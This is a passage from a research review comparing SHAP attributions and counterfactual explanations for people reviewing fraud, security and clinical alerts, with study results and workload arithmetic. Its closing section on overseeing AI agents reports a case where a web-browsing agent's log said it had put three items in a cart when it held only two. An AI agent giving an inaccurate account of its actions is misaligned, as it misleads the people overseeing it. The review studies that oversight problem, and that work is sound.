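| Liedeker and colleagues | Sentences naming inputs and counterfactual sentences | Roughly: one to three inputs in each |
| Kölmel and colleagues | Three ways of controlling counterfactuals | Yes, but without attributions |
| Cau and Spano | SHAP scores and counterfactuals | No: a bar for every input against three altered cases |
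| Rajhans | Counterfactuals, written reasons and confidence bars | No: similar screen space but different content |
| Lee and Chew | Features with and without counterfactuals | No: one version added text |
| Brown and colleagues | Attributions and counterfactuals | No: 5.6 inputs on average against 3.8 |

The only roughly equal comparison of the two formats, by Liedeker and colleagues, measured understandability, not effort. To find out which format is less demanding, researchers would have to match the two in medium and number of inputs, and measure workload as well as accuracy. In *Mechanistic and Counterfactual Explanations in XAI*, Zohrabi and Johnson plan a related experiment that will randomly assign people to feature importance or counterfactuals, then compare how well they think they understand the AI's advice with how well they actually do.

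## Which formats suit people who review alerts in high-stakes work

Nurses, fraud analysts and security analysts work through queues of alerts, most of which turn out to be harmless. Few of the people in those experiments had a queue. An explanation that helps someone think through a single case may not be worth the time when there are hundreds to review.

### Rare true cases and a full record

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical arrangement at a large online retailer. A model gives every payment a risk score from 0 to 1,000. The system approves payments below 500 (82% of the total) and declines those above 617 (3%). Analysts review the ones in between, about 15% of which are fraudulent. Because the system has already settled the clearest cases, analysts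 get those where the score is least informative.

Besides the score, the analysts see the billing and delivery addresses, the items, the location of the buyer's device and the card's history. An explanation computed from these same facts adds no new evidence about the payment.

Security work is similar. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), which reports fieldwork in a security operations center, found that analysts repeatedly gather evidence from several systems and then use local knowledge to decide. In response, it introduced an assistant that collects the evidence and leaves the decision to the analysts. Analysts can also differ widely in how many alerts they escalate. In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026), three analysts working through the same unranked queue escalated 62%, 24% and 17% of its alerts. If an experiment gives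 each format to a different handful of analysts, differences between the analysts could easily look like effects of the formats.

Mistakes also differ in severity, since a missed deterioration can kill a patient while a needless trip to the bedside wastes a few minutes. Even a correct alert may not change care, because staff may already know about the problem. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cites a survey about 362 sepsis alerts in which 30% of nurses, and 9% of doctors and other providers, said an alert had led them to change a patient's care.

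### Students judging alerts

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) tested whether attributions help people separate true alerts from false ones. Most of the 159 participants were students, and the alerts came from standard datasets.

In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged ten cases in which a model had classified a person as earning more than $50,000 a year. They judged each case first from five facts and the model's confidence score, then again after seeing a SHAP chart. Accuracy was 59% before the chart and 61% after it. In a separate round with different cases, average mental effort was 4.7 out of 9 without SHAP and 4.8 with it.

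Weerts and colleagues also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen size. The tests ruled out a difference of 5 percentage points in accuracy or half a point in effort. This is stronger evidence than the usual finding of no significant difference, but it covers only a few cases, and students who had just committed to an answer may have been reluctant to change it.

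A second experiment avoided that problem by showing each person each case only once. Its 57 participants, mainly graduate students, judged predictions about pupils' mathematics results from 13 facts. SHAP again made no significant difference to accuracy, but this estimate was much less precise. For someone with a 50% chance of being right without SHAP, the 95% interval for their chance with it runs from about 33% to 72%.

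The SHAP charts changed what people paid attention to. In one case, 11 of the 29 people who saw a chart mentioned the pupil's absences, compared with 2 of the 20 who saw no chart. A chart can draw a reviewer's attention to a fact she would have missed, but still not make her decisions noticeably better.

### Three fraud analysts

The retailer's own analysts took part in two experiments. In the earlier one, reported in *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), three analysts judged real payments from the range that people normally review. They worked first with the payment record alone, then with the model's score added, and finally with an explanation too. Each explanation listed six inputs, in red if they raised the risk and in green if they lowered it. The attributions came from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, a method designed for models made of decision trees.

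| What analysts saw | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Good payments declined | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Record and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

The model's score made the analysts faster but less accurate, and adding explanations seemed to restore most of the lost accuracy. Accuracy was almost 9 points higher with SHAP than with the score alone. But none of the three explanation methods was significantly better than the score alone, and the analysts were most accurate without the model.

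Jesus and colleagues also made the task unrealistic by using a sample in which half the payments were fraudulent. With that split, an accuracy of 51% is about what random guessing would achieve. Analysts used to much less fraud will approve too many payments in such a sample, and these analysts missed about two thirds to three quarters of the fraud.

The most common input in LIME's explanations appeared in about 90% of them, so it would do little to help an analyst tell one alert from another. TreeInterpreter's most common input appeared in 45% of its explanations.

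### The redesign

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and new payments, and changed several things:

- The share of fraud was the real 15%.
- Analysts could escalate a payment to a senior colleague as well as approve or decline it.
- Each condition had 500 payments, up from 200 or 300.
- Two placebo conditions showed explanations built from random inputs or from plainly irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.
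- The main measure was money.

The money measure starts from what the retailer would earn if every decision were correct. A good customer's purchase counts as four times its value, because the researchers expected later purchases worth another three times as much. Declining a good payment costs 0.8 times its value, since there is a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the later purchases. Approving a fraudulent payment costs three times its value. With each kind of payment added up in dollars, the share of revenue lost is

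(3 × fraud approved + 0.8 × good payments declined) / (4 × all good payments)

Missing a $100 fraud is therefore as bad as declining $375 of good payments.

| What analysts saw | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Escalated | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 |
| Record and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51.3 |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67.3 |
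| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 57.7 |
| With random inputs | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant inputs | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62.2 |

This time the score made the analysts faster and more accurate than they were with the record alone. Adding explanations to the score made no significant difference to accuracy or revenue lost, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. The analysts did about as well with random inputs as with genuine attributions.

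Accuracy is a poor measure of performance in this setting. An analyst who approved every payment would be right about 85% of the time, more often than in any condition in the table, but would catch no fraud. Of the conditions tested, LIME had the highest accuracy and also the greatest loss of revenue.

The slowdown with SHAP is smaller than it looks. Amarasinghe and colleagues added ten minutes to the time for every escalated payment, and the published averages appear to include this. If so, escalations account for about 19 of the 67 seconds with SHAP and 13 of the 51 seconds with the score alone, and the analysts' own time rose by about 10 seconds instead of 16. Practice may explain some of those 10 seconds. SHAP was the first kind of explanation the analysts saw, and the placebos were the last, by which time the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations.

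The analysts said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME, but their results did not improve. Afterwards, one analyst described giving up on explanations that didn't make sense, while another had carefully checked them against the record. They wanted explanations that were easy to verify and some indication of how accurate similar ones had been.

The experiment can't rule out a gain large enough to matter to a retailer. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a 90% interval for revenue lost of 6.8% to 11.2% with the score alone and 7.8% to 11.6% with SHAP. Martin and colleagues then replaced the analysts with computer programs that learned to detect fraud from the same information. The programs also did not do significantly better with explanations than without them, which suggests that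 the attributions added little information about fraud to what was already in the record and the score.

They also removed the record, leaving a program with only the score and the top six attributions. With SHAP, the loss rose only from 8.1% to 9.7%. An analyst might therefore save time by reading six facts instead of 112, a different use for attributions from the one in the earlier experiments. No analysts have tried this, and the analysts Martin and colleagues interviewed thought that all the facts matter about equally when a payment is legitimate.

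### Newer studies of alerts

The fraud experiments did not include counterfactuals, and none of the newer studies of fraud, intensive care, cybersecurity and industrial control tests them on live alerts.

The closest study to high-stakes alert review is Rajhans's experiment on simulated security alerts. Participants were fairly accurate with counterfactuals but found them the most effortful format. They changed their first judgment in 19% of cases with counterfactuals and 12% with the confidence bar, which fits the idea that counterfactuals prompt people to reconsider.

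*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) reports a large benefit from a system that includes SHAP. The software learns which parts of the record are useful for each kind of network alert and suggests them to the reviewer. It shows the evidence for and against each type of attack without recommending an answer. In a test with 13 people who were not security analysts, accuracy improved by 21% and the time per alert fell by 24%. But participants received the suggestions and the SHAP scores together, and the suggestions may well have been more useful.

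Other researchers have avoided the problem of recruiting analysts. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) relies mainly on simulated analysts, which can't show how a tired person with other alerts waiting would behave. Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, compared attributions, rules and counterfactuals with 179 people and found that the style of explanation made a significant difference. Each participant judged four loan applications, two of which the model got wrong. An analyst would soon stop using a model with that error rate at work.

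Explanations are common in medical AI but rarely tested. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of models for sepsis in intensive care, found 64 studies that reported explanations, most often from SHAP. Few studies linked them to what clinicians did. One obstacle is that hospitals generally can't test a system on live patients until regulators certify it as a medical device.

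### What clinicians ask for

In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 15 German professionals who treat heart disease: 12 cardiologists, 2 heart failure nurses and an internist. They showed the participants a prototype that uses seven blood values to predict whether a patient's heart failure is about to get worse. By default, it alerts the cardiologist when the risk is above 67%.

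Each clinician saw three explanations of the same prediction: a SHAP bar chart, a table of three counterfactuals, and a rule based on two blood values. Twelve of the 15 ranked SHAP first, two chose the rule, and one chose the counterfactuals, although the counterfactuals had a better average rank than the rule. The clinicians liked how quickly they could read the bars. Seven complained that the counterfactual table was complex or slow to read, and six at first mistook its rows for successive measurements of one patient. One cardiologist said that a sodium level of 155 would be "incompatible with life".

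Eight participants wanted a combination of formats, so Haas and colleagues propose a layered display that shows SHAP by default and lets reviewers open counterfactuals with a click when a prediction seems doubtful or the stakes are high. The rule would be another option.

These are preferences from participants who saw only one case and made no treatment decisions. The formats also differed in appearance, so the ranking may reflect the difference between bar charts and dense tables as much as the difference between attributions and counterfactuals. Ten participants valued SHAP because it agreed with their clinical judgment, but a chart that matches what a cardiologist already thinks may reassure her about a false alert as easily as a true one. The 39 clinicians who rated explanations in Brown and colleagues' study also preferred attributions, but they made no decisions either.

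Intensive care staff in one Australian study cared more about accurate alerts than accurate explanations of any kind. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses about a tool that warns of patient deterioration up to eight hours ahead. Half asked for explanations to be simple, short and optional, and some thought junior staff would need them most.

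Rahman and colleagues also showed the staff cases where two explanation methods gave different reasons for the same alert. This did not trouble them much, since they would examine the patient anyway. But all the alerts in these cases were correct. Conflicting reasons might matter more when the alert is false and a busy nurse is deciding whether the patient needs to be examined.

The layered display remains untested in the form that Haas and colleagues propose. Rajhans tested a version with a confidence bar and optional written reasons. The proposed design may also miss some errors, because reviewers who open the counterfactuals only when they doubt the model would rarely open them for a mistake that they and the model share. A hospital could address this by opening the counterfactuals automatically for the highest-stakes decisions and for a random sample of the rest.

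### What extra seconds cost in a shift

Whether a slower format is worthwhile depends on how much other work the reviewer must leave undone to use it. In the stroke study by Lee and Chew, people took an average of 57 seconds per decision with feature explanations alone and 75 seconds with counterfactuals as well. These times are only illustrative for alert review, because the participants were scoring videos of patients' movements.

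Suppose a reviewer works for eight hours without a break, 10% of alerts are true, and she recognizes 70% of the true ones she sees.

| | 57 seconds per alert | 75 seconds per alert |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts reviewed in eight hours | 505 | 384 |
| True alerts among them | about 51 | about 38 |
| True alerts caught at 70% recognition | about 35 | about 27 |
| Recognition needed to catch 35 | 70% | about 92% |

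The slower format would have to raise recognition from 70% to about 92% just to catch as many true alerts. The share of true alerts makes no difference to this figure, because it cancels out:

recognition needed = current recognition × (slower time / faster time)

If each alert took more than about 81 seconds, she would catch fewer cases than she does now, even if she recognized every one she reviewed. The same calculation applies to feature attributions such as SHAP. Going by the published times, SHAP slowed the fraud analysts from 51 to 67 seconds per alert. To make up for a slowdown that large, a reviewer would also have to recognize about 92% of cases. But the analysts caught a smaller share of the fraud with SHAP than without it.

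The calculation assumes that the queue never runs out and is in random order. If only 300 alerts arrive in a shift, the reviewer can finish them all with either format, and any improvement in recognition is a gain. Sorting the queue by risk also helps the slower format, because the alerts she doesn't reach are less likely to be true. If 5% of the 121 unreached alerts were true instead of 10%, and the total number of true alerts stayed the same, the recognition she needed would fall from 92% to about 80%. A slower format could also be worthwhile if it reduced needless interventions, which the table doesn't include.

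Layering changes the calculation the most. If she opened the counterfactuals for one alert in ten and spent the full 18 extra seconds each time, she would average about 59 seconds per alert. She would then need to recognize only about 72% of the true alerts she saw, which is much easier, provided she opens the counterfactuals for the right alerts.

### Matching the format to the decision

Reviewing alerts involves several decisions, and the evidence for a suitable display is much better for some of them than for others.

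| Decision | Display that seems to fit | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting a queue | The score, without explanations | Partly tested: attributions slowed fraud analysts without a measurable benefit, though they reviewed payments one at a time |
| Dismissing an alert | The record and a counterfactual about a reading that can be checked | Mostly inferred, with some support from simulated security alerts |
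| Choosing an intervention | Guidance on what to do, with neither format as the main source | Inferred |
| Checking whether the model has gone wrong | Attributions for many alerts at once | Tested for one kind of data error, without counterfactuals |

A reviewer doesn't need feature attributions or counterfactual explanations to sort a queue, only how likely each alert is to be true and how much a mistake would cost. For example, a $2,000 payment with a 10% chance of fraud puts $200 at risk on average, while a $50 payment with a 40% chance puts $20 at risk, so the reviewer should check the larger payment first.

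The case for a short counterfactual is strongest when a reviewer is deciding whether to dismiss an alert, as with the nurse's loose oxygen sensor. A display could show in one line that no single normal reading would have silenced the alarm, which would rule out one loose sensor as the whole explanation. But a counterfactual can make dismissal too easy. In the stroke study, therapists who saw counterfactuals rejected more of the model's right answers as well as more of its wrong ones. A counterfactual that points to the sensor is a reason to check it, but the nurse should still check the patient.

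Neither format shows how a treatment would affect a patient. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, which describes a planned hospital trial of cardiac arrest alerts, considers SHAP values unhelpful for choosing an intervention. The researchers plan to give staff practical guidance on responding to alerts and to measure how soon patients receive treatment. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026) raises a similar objection about a factory system that used SHAP to identify a worker's chest movement and maximum heart rate as the main signs of fatigue, but gave the supervisor no instruction to act on.

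Counterfactuals are more like advice when the inputs are settings that someone controls. *Sample-Efficient Counterfactual Tuning for Compressor Pressure Control* (2025) uses them to search for the smallest safe change to an industrial controller that brings the pressure back within its limits. People's preferences may reflect this difference. In a smart-home experiment that Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang describe in *From Facts to Foils* (2025), 17 participants preferred counterfactuals when they wanted to fix a problem and plain causal explanations when they were short of time. An engineer retuning a compressor could therefore want a different format from a nurse answering an alarm.

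A supervisor or data scientist usually checks whether the model itself has gone wrong, because the signs appear across many alerts. In the experiment by Chen, Johnson and colleagues, people who saw SHAP scores for 1,000 cases together could often tell that the training data contained a particular error. A fraud manager could likewise notice that one input ranks first in 90% of alerts and ask why.

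Counterfactuals may be more useful here as automatic tests than as explanations for analysts to read. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), a paper on money-laundering alerts, measures how often software can find a small change that reverses a decision, and whether the decision stays the same after an irrelevant change. A bank could run such tests without taking up its analysts' time. They would show whether the system responds to the right evidence, but not whether it helps analysts make better decisions.

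### From tables of numbers to AI agents

Some people now review the work of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Two studies with human participants have tested how best to explain an agent's actions, but neither compared attributions with counterfactuals.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies with 12 people each. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web on a person's behalf and lists its steps. In the first study, participants and the agent together got the wrong answer in ten of twelve attempts to work out the savings from annual aquarium passes. In another task, the log recorded that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two items.

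The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process and the most with a list of the task's requirements. Those who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by pointing to the agent's reasonable approach.

In the third study, the researchers designed a display of the requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Attributions had also made the fraud analysts more confident without improving their decisions, so at least this risk seems to apply to reviewing agents as well as tables of numbers.

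Counterfactuals did better in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), which concerns agents that learn by trial and error. Participants saw how the agent's surroundings would have had to differ for it to take the action they wanted. This made them significantly better at identifying why the agent had failed and reduced their cognitive load. However, they already knew that something had gone wrong. A person supervising an agent often has to notice a failure before diagnosing it, as does a reviewer whose model is confidently mistaken.

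The comparison between SHAP and counterfactuals is harder to transfer from payments to agents' work. A payment has a fixed list of inputs to score or change, but an agent takes many steps, each of which depends on the ones before it. Changing an early step could alter everything after it, so even a simple counterfactual might require rerunning the whole task.
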